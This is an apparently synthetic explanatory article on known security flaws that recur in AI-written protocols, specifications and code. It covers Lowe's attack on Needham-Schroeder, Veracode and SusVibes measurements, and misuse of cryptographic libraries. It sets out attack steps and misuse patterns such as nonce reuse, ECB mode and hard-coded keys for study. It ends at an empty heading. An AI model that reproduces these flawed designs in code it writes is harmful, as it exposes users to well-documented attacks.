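# AI-written specifications, protocols and proofs that look rigorous but repeat known security flaws

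## What it means for a rigorous-looking document to contain a known flaw

AI assistants now draft security protocols, formal specifications and mathematical proofs as well as ordinary code. People have long taken formal documents as evidence of careful work. A formal-looking artifact is a specification, protocol, proof or piece of security code whose notation and structure make it look carefully checked. Some contain a known flaw, a weakness that a public catalogue, standard or paper had already described when the author, human or machine, wrote the artifact. For software, the standard catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes as a community-developed list of weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities.

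A specification, protocol or proof can look rigorous because it has symbols, numbered steps, definitions and citations. It can also pass a check by a compiler, test suite, reviewer or proof tool. Either property is easy to confuse with security against a stated attacker, but neither implies it.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and what must stay protected. Without one, the word "secure" has no definite meaning. The *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* therefore starts with precise descriptions of the protocol, its goals and the intruder, because only then can the claim "the protocol is secure" be proved or disproved. In *Proving Security Protocols Correct*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson observed that designers seldom specify their security goals in detail, so nobody can be certain what counts as a flaw.

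### Protocols, specifications and proofs

A protocol is a set of rules for which messages two or more parties exchange and what each must check. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, uses the car key fob as the simplest case. Early fobs sent a secret code, which a thief could record and play back later. In a better protocol, the car picks a random number, encrypts it with a key that only the car and the fob hold, and waits for the fob to send back the decrypted number. A recording of yesterday's answer is useless because today's number is different. Such a number is called a nonce, a value that must be used only once with a given key or in a given protocol run. The protocol gives the owner a conditional guarantee that if the car unlocks, the fob was present just now.

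Engineers can test guarantees like this one with tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin, which search a model of the protocol for attacks. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviewed 53 recent studies that used the two tools and found that the property they most often verified was authentication, the assurance of who is at the other end. Both tools assume the Dolev–Yao threat model, in which the attacker controls every communication channel but cannot break the encryption. In the model's usual form today, the attacker may also be a registered user of the system.

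A formal specification states in a logical language what a program or protocol must do. For programs, it usually consists of a precondition P, which must hold before the program C runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold when C ends. A verifier is a program that uses logic to check whether Q holds after C whenever P held before. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for this reasoning and illustrated them with division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, his program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y.

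The proof relies on one equation, x = r + y × q. It holds when the loop starts, because x = x + y × 0. It still holds after each pass, because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q. When the loop stops, its condition has failed, so r < y. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates such proofs. The programmer writes the conditions, often including the equation for the loop, and the tool carries out the proof without running the program.

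Hoare's theorem has no precondition, so it covers y = 0. In that case the program keeps subtracting zero and never finishes. The theorem is still true, because it only concerns what holds if the program finishes. Hoare knew this, and called the property he had proved a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness.

A short Dafny lesson from LEAP at Chapman handles division by zero by making b ≠ 0 a precondition of dividing a by b. The caller is then responsible for meeting that condition, and the verifier reports an error at any call that might pass a zero. With that precondition and no postcondition, though, the verifier would accept a "division" that always returned 0. Such a specification is weak because it accepts wrong behaviour. A misled specification is worse because it describes what faulty code does instead of what somebody required. A proof establishes that a conclusion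 follows from its premises, but a person has to judge whether the premises fit the world and whether the conclusion is the one anybody needed.

### Rigour and checks without security

A specification can look rigorous and still contain a security flaw. The draft of the international standard CCITT X.509 included a three-message protocol for signed communication, with timestamps, nonces and digital signatures, but suggested that the recipient need not check the timestamp on the first message. Burrows, Abadi and Needham pointed out in *A Logic of Authentication* (1990) that nothing else in the protocol established that the first message was recent, so an intruder could replay an old message and from then on impersonate its sender.

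The best example involving a machine check is Paulson's own. In *Mechanized proofs for a recursive authentication protocol*, Paulson (1997) verified a protocol that hands out session keys (keys for a single conversation) along a chain of any number of parties. His main theorem was that neighbouring honest parties receive their keys correctly even if others in the chain are compromised. To get round American export controls, however, the protocol's designers had hidden each key with exclusive-or instead of encrypting it. Exclusive-or combines the key bit by bit with a random-looking number, and applying the same number again recovers the key. Paulson recalls that he had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, thought that part rather silly, and verified a version with real encryption.

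Ryan and Schneider (1998) then broke the exclusive-or version in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol*. A party in the middle of the chain needs two keys, one for each neighbour, and the server hid both by combining each with the same number. Combining the two hidden keys cancels that number and leaves the two keys combined with each other, so anyone who knows one key can work out the other. One dishonest participant in the chain can therefore recover every key from that run. Nobody found a mistake in Paulson's proof, which was about a different protocol from the one people could have deployed.

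### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

The most famous case is older and needs only three messages. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, wanted two computers on an open network to be able to confirm each other's identity. One of their protocols uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with A's public key and only A, who holds the matching secret key, can decrypt it. The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and the other three do the authentication. Here {X}Ka stands for X encrypted with A's public key, and Na and Nb are nonces that A and B choose:

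- Message 1, A → B: {Na, A}Kb
- Message 2, B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
- Message 3, A → B: {Nb}Kb

The reasoning behind it is attractive. Only B can open message 1, so when Na comes back in message 2, A concludes that B is present. Likewise, only A can open message 2, so B concludes that A is present when Nb comes back in message 3.

Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that B's conclusion does not follow. The intruder, I, is an ordinary network user with his own public key, and the attack begins when A opens a normal session with him.

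1. A sends I the usual first message, {Na, A}Ki.
2. I decrypts it, encrypts the contents again for B, and sends {Na, A}Kb while posing as A.
3. B replies to A with {Na, Nb}Ka. I intercepts this reply but cannot read it.
4. I passes it on to A unchanged, as if it were his own reply in the session that A opened.
5. A finds Na inside, as expected, and returns the other nonce to I as {Nb}Ki.
6. I decrypts that, learns Nb, and sends {Nb}Kb to B.

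B now believes that A has set up a session with him, though A has never tried to contact B. The attacker, I, did this without breaking any encryption, by using A to decrypt the one message he could not decrypt himself. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker sits between two parties and normally poses as each to the other, but here only B is deceived about who he is talking to. In Lowe's example, B is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity, so I can ask it to move £1,000 from A's account to his own.

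The fix adds only B's name to message 2, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. At step 4, A expects I's name, finds B's, and stops.

Lowe's follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, found the attack with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a small model. The original protocol gave A sound assurance about B but failed to give B the same assurance about A. The tool found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply one on this small system. His proof assumes that an intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces, although some ways of encrypting long messages allow this. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with standard, provably secure encryption in place of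 the idealised kind.

The flaw lasted seventeen years despite expert attention. Burrows and colleagues, including Needham himself, had analyzed the protocol using a formal logic of belief. They reported that A and B could be tricked into accepting old public keys, a real weakness that others had already noticed, but otherwise derived the conclusions one would hope for. Lowe, citing an earlier version of their work, called it an incorrect proof. That may be a little harsh, since Burrows and colleagues had said in their introduction that they did not attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. One of their premises was that B believed Nb was a secret between himself and A (and anyone they trusted). A breaks that secrecy at step 5 by giving Nb to I, so their premises ruled out this attack.

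Needham had a similar complaint about the attack. Paulson, who knew him, reports that he was "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could read, alter and replay anything on the network, but its protocols were meant for "principals that choose to communicate securely", and the intruder I in Lowe's attack is not one of those. Under that weaker threat model Lowe's attack is impossible, and Paulson concludes that the protocol is correct by its own criteria. This seems logically right, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the three messages without the paper's assumptions, on a network where some users are dishonest.

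### When a flaw counts as known

By the definition above, Needham and Schroeder did not repeat a known flaw, since nobody had described it in 1978. But the idea behind the repair was already in their paper. For another protocol, they explained that the server's reply must include the intended recipient's name, or an intruder could redirect A to somebody else. Burrows and colleagues later described an attack on X.509 in which the intruder induces A to open a session with him, and one fix they proposed was to add B's name to the last message. By 1994 Needham and Martín Abadi had turned this into a general principle, that a message should name a party explicitly if that party's identity is essential to its meaning, but they had not applied it to this protocol. Lowe quoted the principle when he presented his repair.

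After 1995 there is no such ambiguity, because anybody who proposes the original three messages for an open network is repeating a published flaw with a published repair. The public text used to train a language model could include both versions, which differ by one name in one message. *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find attacks, and it uses newly written flawed protocols because a model might have memorized the old ones. Reading about a flaw is different from avoiding it, as the previous paragraph shows for humans.

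A listed attack may not be real. Paulson describes a conference talk in which a student presented an "attack" that put random junk into a timestamp field. The junk would have had the wrong length and failed the check, but the attack had gone into a database researchers used to evaluate verifiers. So a flaw should count as known only if it is a real weakness under the applicable threat model, which a catalogue entry does not prove.

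### Design flaws and implementation bugs

The Needham-Schroeder flaw is a design flaw, so a programmer who follows the protocol exactly still builds a vulnerable system. An implementation bug occurs when the code departs from a sound design. For example, if a programmer implements Lowe's repaired protocol but forgets to compare the name in message 2 with the party A meant to contact, the attack works again. A known flaw can be of either kind, and so can cryptographic misuse, which means calling a sound cryptographic function in a way that removes its protection.

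The distinction matters because bugs and design flaws need different remedies. Peterson (2006) argued in *Bugs and flaws* that a programmer can and should fix a bug where it occurs, whereas a design flaw may need a countermeasure at a different level of the system. A verifier that compares code with a specification can expose the forgotten comparison if the specification requires it. If the specification itself leaves out B's name, the same verifier will pass code that is open to Lowe's attack. MITRE lets users filter the CWE by the development phase in which a weakness enters. In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, founded a Center for Secure Design to shift some of the field's attention from bugs to common design flaws.

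Some published cases could count as either design flaws or implementation flaws. *Incorrect Implementation*, part of a study of the recursive protocol that Paulson verified, treats the exclusive-or as an implementation decision. Paulson describes it as a feature of the protocol that he chose to ignore, which would make it a design flaw. Both descriptions are fair, depending on which document counts as the plan. This can be hard to settle for AI-written work, because an assistant may produce the protocol and the code in one answer, leaving no independent plan from which the code could depart.

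## How often AI-written code contains documented weaknesses

Researchers have measured known flaws in AI-written code far more often than in AI-written protocols, specifications or proofs. In the best-known early test, from 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 programming scenarios in which a weakness from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous could easily arise, and had Copilot complete the code, mostly in C and Python. They checked the 1,689 resulting programs mainly with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which searches code for weaknesses without running it. About 40% of the programs contained a vulnerability.

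Another group rewrote those scenarios as plain-language requests that never name the weakness. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 of these requests to seven AI tools, asking for Python each time. One request was for a web page that takes an image's name and returns the file. Google's Gemini wrote code that accepted any name, so a visitor could ask for files outside the image folder. IBM's watsonx used a library function that prevents this.

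All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. The severity is weak evidence about the tools, because Morkonda and colleagues rated it by type of weakness, and 75 of their 81 requests targeted a type they had rated critical or high. The tools are also old. They include Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are several generations behind the models in the studies below.

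### Veracode's tests of more than 100 models

The longest series of measurements comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, describes the method. In each task, the model receives only a single function with part of its body missing and an instruction to fill the gap. A comment in the gap describes what the missing code should do. Each gap can be filled securely or insecurely, and the instruction does not mention security. Veracode wrote 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python).

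Veracode compiles each function if necessary and runs its own static analyser on it. The function passes if the analyser finds no flaw. Code that does not compile goes into a separate count. Veracode does not test whether the function does what the comment asked.

In July 2026, the 11 newest models Veracode had tested averaged a pass rate of 56%. Its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), wrongly attributes this figure to the more than 100 models tested since the series began. The average has hardly changed from the 55% in both Veracode's first report and its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), although almost all the code now compiles. Large models did only slightly better than small ones (53% versus 51%), and models specialised for coding did no better than general ones.

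The average rose clearly for the first time in the October update, by six points to 62% (Veracode, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), the developer Jeroen Vonk pointed out that Veracode had tested 18 models this time instead of 11. Some of the rise may therefore come from a stronger set of models.

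The record is also a smaller improvement than Veracode's comparison suggests. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, which GPT-5.5 scored in July, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The best score has therefore risen by one percentage point in a year, or about one task in 80. If the 80 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of more than five points, so small gaps between models are little evidence of a real difference.

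Pass rates differ enormously between weaknesses:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | The code uses a broken or risky algorithm | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A user's text runs as part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | A user's text runs as part of a web page | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | A user's text forges entries in a log file | 12% | 12.6% |

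The high rate for cryptography covers only the choice of algorithm, which leaves out every way of misusing a sound one.

Each weakness has 20 tasks, so the four rates should average to the headline figures of 56% for July and 62% for October. They average 49% and 50% instead. Vonk noticed the October mismatch but could not explain it. The most likely reason is that the breakdown pools every model since the series began, while the headline figures cover only the newest ones.

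If so, the table understates what recent models can do, which weakens Veracode's explanation of the pattern. A programmer can prevent SQL injection with one fixed habit, the parameterised query, which keeps the user's text separate from the command, and a model can learn that habit as a surface pattern. According to Veracode, cross-site scripting and log injection are harder to avoid because doing so requires tracing where a piece of text came from and where it ends up. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve.

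The company's own scores make that hard to believe. GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the 80 tasks, or about 58. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, it must also have passed about 18 of the other 40 (roughly 45%), which test weaknesses where the average model passes 12 to 18%.

The task design may also explain some of the low rates. A single function does not show whether another part of the program has already cleaned the text, and Veracode avoided variable names that would make this obvious. Cleaning the text anyway is safer. A model may omit this step because it fails to detect the danger or because it follows the common practice of cleaning input elsewhere, and the test results do not show which.

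### Code that works and is also secure

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of whether AI-written code works and is secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, gave 200 coding tasks to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

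Kabanov drew the tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. The CyberSecEval tasks require short snippets of code. SusVibes comes from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), by Songwen Zhao and colleagues ("vibe coding" means letting an AI write software from loose instructions). Zhao and colleagues found features in open-source projects that a human programmer had once written with a vulnerability, and they ask an AI agent, a model that can read and edit files by itself, to build the same features. The projects average more than 200,000 lines of code. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the old vulnerability.

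Zhao's group reported that the agent that produced the most working code on the benchmark got 57% of the tasks right, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Telling agents which weakness to look out for raised the share of secure solutions by about three percentage points but lowered the share of working solutions by up to seven.

Kabanov's most important result for this subject is that the models reproduced vulnerabilities documented before the models were trained. When he asked directly, they could often name the right defence. In several of the cases he audited, a model wrote the exact defence in its planning notes and then produced code without it. As with Needham and Abadi's naming principle, stating the defence did not guarantee its use.

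Kabanov also tried to close the gap. Lagonsin gives these results:

- A general instruction to follow security best practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks.
- A setting that made the models reason for longer did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.
- A requirement to write a threat model before the code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%.
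- A security review after the threat model and the code raised it further, to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost.

Kabanov's result on longer reasoning seems to contradict Veracode's finding that reasoning models (those that work through a problem in text before they answer) average 56%, against 51% for the rest. But Veracode compared different models, and reasoning models also tend to be newer. Kabanov changed one setting on the same models, which better tests whether reasoning itself helps. His result covers only four models, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including the two models at the top of Veracode's October ranking.

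### Why the rates differ

All four models in Kabanov's study also appear in Veracode's July results. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* confirms that GPT-5.5 scored 68% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in Veracode's tests, but none of the four scored above 36% in Kabanov's. Both studies tested these models and came out in the same month, so the gap must come from their different ways of measuring.

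Reported rates of secure code depend partly on the denominator. *SecureVibe* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write safer code, distinguishes the share of first attempts that pass the functional tests from the share that pass both the functional and the security tests. If a model gives N answers, of which W work and S both work and are secure, the second rate is S/N. Someone who has a working program and wants to know whether it is safe needs S/W.

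If 90% of answers work and 30% both work and are secure, then S/W is 30/90, so two thirds of the working answers contain the flaw. The difference between S/N and S/W grows when fewer answers work. For the best-working agent in Zhao's study, 57% of solutions worked and 11.8% both worked and were secure. Its S/W is therefore 11.8/57, or about 21%, which means about 79% of its working solutions were insecure.

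S/N can also improve when working code is no more likely to be secure. Suppose 45% of a model's answers work and a third of those are secure, so S/N is 15%. If 90% of its successor's answers work and a third of those are secure, S/N doubles to 30%. A user who runs only working code is no safer than before, and now has twice as much insecure code that appears to be fine.

Published accounts of Kabanov's study confuse the two rates. Lagonsin gives 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, while the funder's page for the study, Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, gives the same numbers as a share of the working code. The difference is small because nearly all the answers worked. With 90% working, 30% of all answers is 33% of the working ones, and 30% of the working ones is 27% of all answers. Veracode's figure covers all code that compiles, including code that does the wrong thing, so it is neither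 S/N nor S/W.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. All of these studies use tasks that invite a particular flaw, but the flaw is much harder to avoid in some tasks than in others. In half of Veracode's tasks, the secure answer is standard practice that most models have learned. Every SusVibes task is one that a human programmer has already got wrong, in a large project where the relevant code may be spread over several files. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports vulnerabilities in about 83% of the code that leading agents wrote for SusVibes tasks. That is close to the figure from Zhao's group and far from Veracode's 44%.

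Detectors also give different results. In the Carleton study, CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses, partly because it had no rules for three of them. Morkonda and colleagues then had GPT-4o search for the missing types. The same code would have looked much safer if they had used CodeQL alone. But GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it was checking some of its own code, and language models can report flaws that are not there.

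Veracode chose its four weaknesses partly because its analyser is accurate on them, which meant the company didn't have to review the results by hand. The analyser ignores the order in which statements run and which branch the program takes, so in principle it could flag safe code. SusVibes avoids that problem by running the code, but its security tests look for one known vulnerability, so a solution that introduces a different one can still pass.

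Veracode, Checkmarx and Endor Labs all sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. Veracode measures its pass rates with the kind of scanner it sells, and its July press release ends by recommending its own products. Checkmarx initiated and paid for Kabanov's study, though it states that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. Still, Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes at Carnegie Mellon University and reported lower rates of secure code than either Veracode or Kabanov, so commercial interest is unlikely to be the main reason the figures are so poor.

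### From test tasks to production code

None of these rates measures the share of production code that contains a flaw. Veracode tested models without the tools, safeguards or human review that a company might add. Checkmarx cites Google's statement that AI generates roughly 75% of Google's new code and that engineers review it. A failure rate measured before such review cannot show how many flaws remain.

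The published numbers are also easy to combine wrongly. In its July report, Veracode wrote that AI authors about half of the committed code in teams that have adopted these tools, which the press release shortened to half of all committed code. Multiplying that half by the 44% failure rate would wrongly suggest that 22% of new code is vulnerable, because the 44% applies only to functions in which one of the four weaknesses can arise. Most functions never touch a database, a web page, a log or a cipher. Nobody in these studies counted how many do, but if it were, for example, five in every hundred, a 44% failure rate would make about two in a hundred vulnerable.

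These rates are not evidence that AI writes less secure code than people do. The human score on SusVibes is zero because Zhao and colleagues selected only tasks that a person had failed. In a comparison by Asare and colleagues, described in Morkonda and colleagues' review of earlier work, models did about as well as human developers on security. In experiments, Perry and colleagues found that developers using an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference.

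Tracing real vulnerabilities back to their origin would give a better estimate of how often AI-written code is flawed. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar attempts this for vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Such a count can show that AI-written flaws get through review and into released software, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how much AI-written code the same projects contain. The tracing also fails whenever a programmer pastes in an assistant's code without recording its source.

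## Cryptographic code that runs correctly and protects nothing

Veracode's cryptography tasks tested only the choice of algorithm, but most cryptographic failures come after that choice. *Beyond Static Tools* (2024) summarises a study by Lazar and colleagues of 269 vulnerabilities related to cryptography. Application developers who misused a cryptographic library caused 83% of the vulnerabilities, and faulty implementations of the algorithms caused 17%.

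This kind of misuse is hard to notice because the program works. The obvious test is to encrypt a message, decrypt the result, and check that the original comes back. That test passes even if the key is written in the source code, every message uses the same nonce, and anyone on the network can alter the ciphertext (the encrypted message) undetected. Security depends on what someone without the key can learn or change, and the test doesn't check this because it involves only parties who hold the key.

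### What each misuse breaks

Many ciphers compute a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from a key and a nonce. They then encrypt the message by combining it with the keystream using exclusive-or (XOR), the operation that hid the session keys in the protocol Ryan and Schneider broke. AES, the most widely used standard cipher, works this way in counter mode (CTR) and Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). The same key and nonce always produce the same keystream, so a program that reuses a nonce with the same key reuses the keystream.

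Suppose the keystream is 0101 and a program encrypts two messages with it:

- 0110 XOR 0101 = 0011
- 1011 XOR 0101 = 1110

An eavesdropper who sees 0011 and 1110 can combine them to get 1101. Combining the two original messages gives the same result (0110 XOR 1011 = 1101), because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper knows or guesses that the first message was 0110, then 1101 XOR 0110 gives the second, 1011. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) explains that in GCM, a repeated nonce also lets an attacker recover the key that authenticates messages and then forge new ones. The CWE lists this weakness as CWE-323, but the US government's vulnerability database had labelled one such case as only an exposure of information.

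An initialisation vector (IV) is the starting value for an encryption mode. In counter mode, it serves as the nonce and must never repeat. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the program XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program XORs it with the IV, which must be random. If the IV is constant, two messages that begin alike produce ciphertexts that begin alike.

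Electronic codebook mode (ECB) has no IV and encrypts each block separately, so equal plaintext blocks always produce equal ciphertext blocks under the same key. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, show why this fails the standard definition of privacy. An attacker submits two messages, one made of two identical blocks and one made of two different blocks, and receives the encryption of one of them. He can always tell which message was encrypted by checking whether the two ciphertext blocks match, whereas a secure scheme would let him do no better than guess.

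Encryption without authentication hides a message but does not stop anyone from changing it. In the example above, an attacker who flips the last bit of the ciphertext 0011 sends 0010, which decrypts to 0111 instead of 0110. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the message, and the recipient gets no warning. GCM lets the recipient detect the change by attaching a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and no longer matches if even one bit changes.

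A hard-coded key is written into the program, so everyone who has the program also has the key. One mobile game with at least 50 million installations encrypted its network traffic with such a key. Egele's group extracted the key from the app and used it to decrypt their own recorded traffic.

Weak randomness has the same effect but is harder to notice. Ordinary random number generators, such as Python's random module, are meant for simulations and games, and an attacker may be able to predict their output. Even a secure generator fails if the program starts it from a constant, because it may then produce the same numbers on every run. Programs that turn a password into a key also need a salt, a random value that makes the result different for each user, so that an attacker cannot prepare one table of guesses for everybody. They should also repeat the computation many times to slow down guessing.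 With 1,000 repetitions, each guess takes 1,000 times as much computation.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named server. To protect a connection, a program must check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that it names the intended server. Without the signature check, anyone can write a certificate in a bank's name. If the program skips the name check, an attacker can present a genuine certificate for his own website, much as Lowe's intruder used his own valid key. Either omission allows a man-in-the-middle attack, even though the connection still encrypts everything and a test against the honest server succeeds.

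### Defaults that people and models copy

Some of these mistakes start in a library or its manual. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026) describes two AES libraries, aes-js for JavaScript and pyaes for Python, that do not require an IV in counter mode. If the programmer leaves it out, the library always uses 1. The introductory example for pyaes omits the IV, so a programmer who follows the manual and encrypts two messages with one key reuses the keystream.

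GitHub estimates that more than 700,000 code repositories use aes-js and nearly 23,000 use pyaes, directly or through another library, but these figures don't show how many are vulnerable. Many of the affected programs that Trail of Bits found were obsolete, and in many others the reuse did little harm.

One of them, though, was strongMan, a tool for managing virtual private networks. It stored users' private keys and certificates in a database and encrypted them all with the same key and the default IV. Certificates are mostly predictable text, so anyone who obtained the database could work out the keystream from a certificate and use it to decrypt the private keys, as in the four-bit example. After Trail of Bits reported the problem, strongMan's maintainer replaced pyaes, added authentication and gave each entry its own derived key. The developer of aes-js had dismissed a complaint about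 the default IV in 2022 with "yadda, yadda, yadda".

Trail of Bits traced copying by people, but evidence from Java suggests that a default can also end up in AI-written code. If a Java programmer asks for AES without naming a mode, the standard library uses ECB. In Egele and colleagues' sample of Android apps, 5,656 used ECB because of this default and only 2,000 specified it. A decade later, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave GPT-4 three tasks that called for encryption with a single key, 30 times each (*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, 2024). None of the programs used the library securely. Most used ECB, in some cases because GPT-4 had named no mode.

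### Java: large differences between tasks

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, had two newer models write 23,760 Java programs for 12 security functions from Mousavi's tasks. The models were GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The request for each function was worded three ways, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions. The researchers counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the required library. They searched the valid programs for 13 known misuses with CryptoGuard, a static analyser, and the first author also reviewed each of those programs by hand.

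When given only the task, Llama misused the library in 58.5% of its valid programs (569 of 973) and GPT-5.5 did so in 36.6% (373 of 1,019). A program could count as valid without doing what the task asked.

Misuse rates varied widely across the 12 functions. For six of them, including symmetric encryption, key derivation and certificate validation, every valid program from Llama contained a misuse. For digital signatures and public-key encryption, neither model's programs contained any misuse. GPT-5.5 did worst on key derivation, key storage and secure connections. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difficult tasks require several decisions that the request doesn't specify. For example, someone who asks for a key derived from a password rarely mentions salts or iteration counts.

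The test may overstate the problem somewhat, because its instructions asked for a complete program with a main function to test it. Such a program needs a password or key, and writing one into the code is natural in a demonstration, but the test counts this as a misuse. It is still dangerous if someone copies the demonstration into a product.

In the other conditions, Lu's group added either a general instruction to write secure, modern code or relevant passages from a collection of 2,954. It contained official documentation, developer guides, secure code examples and descriptions of misuses. One method of searching for passages, BM25, matched keywords, while three others used embeddings, numerical representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. The table shows the share of valid programs with a misuse and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the task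 alone.

| Added to the task | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| General security instruction | 53.3% (−5.2) | 17.7% (−18.9) |
| Passages found by BM25 | 50.6% (−7.9) | 13.2% (−23.4) |
| Passages found by Jina embeddings | 25.8% (−32.7) | 5.6% (−31.0) |
| Passages found by Qwen embeddings | 27.8% (−30.7) | 14.2% (−22.4) |
| Passages found by OpenAI embeddings | 29.5% (−29.0) | 7.4% (−29.2) |
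| Passages chosen by hand | 21.5% (−37.0) | 9.1% (−27.5) |

The general instruction halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but had little effect on Llama's, which fell substantially only when the model was given the relevant material. Keyword search also did little for Llama, probably because it found a suitable passage for only half of the task descriptions, compared with 86% to 92% for the embedding searches.

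The type of source also affected the misuse rate. When Lu's group limited the Qwen search to one type, Llama did best with code examples (21.4% misuse) and worst with the library's reference documentation (45.7%). GPT-5.5 did best with short descriptions of misuses and how to avoid them, producing 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. However, only 94.1% of its programs were valid, compared with 100% when the search covered the whole collection.

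That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions came from the list of misuses that the researchers used for scoring. Lu and colleagues rightly say that it is no evidence about unfamiliar vulnerabilities. For known flaws, however, developers do have a published list. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 often makes documented mistakes that it can avoid when warned about them.

### Rust: familiar misuses and invented functions

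In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder to write programs in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. Each program had to use AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, ciphers with built-in authentication. The study used four styles of prompt and took ten samples for each combination of model, cipher and prompt style, and only 56 of the resulting 240 programs compiled.

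Elsayed and colleagues report vulnerabilities in 32 of the 56 compiled programs (57%). All 32 handled errors unsafely, so they would crash if a cryptographic operation failed. An attacker might use that to shut a service down by sending a damaged message, but it would not reveal any secrets. Only two of the 56 programs (3.6%) had a critical flaw, and Gemini wrote both.

One of the two had the hard-coded key "an example very very secret key.", which looks like something from a manual. The other generated a nonce properly but then used it for two encryptions of the same message. XORing the ciphertexts would reveal nothing new in this case, but the reuse could still help an attacker forge messages. One program is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that nonce reuse is a systematic failure of all three models.

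Two in 56 is also weak evidence for a general rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 12%, and even that may be too narrow, because Elsayed's group used the models' most deterministic setting and the ten samples for each combination may be nearly identical.

Of the 184 programs that did not compile, 41.3% failed because they called functions that, according to Elsayed's group, do not exist. Some of these functions may be real but used wrongly. The paper gives generate_nonce() as an example of an invented function, but one of its own prompts recommends it, and the compiled program with the reused nonce calls it successfully. An invented function is a much safer error than a reused nonce because the program does not compile.

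With a plain request, 21 of 60 programs compiled, but only 4 of 60 did when the prompt made the models first answer three questions, including how to generate keys and nonces securely. Elsayed and colleagues say that models that answered the questions correctly still wrote broken code. This resembles Kabanov's finding that models wrote a defence in their notes and then left it out. But all three models are now old, and a current coding agent would normally see the compiler's errors and try again.

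### What asking for secure code changes

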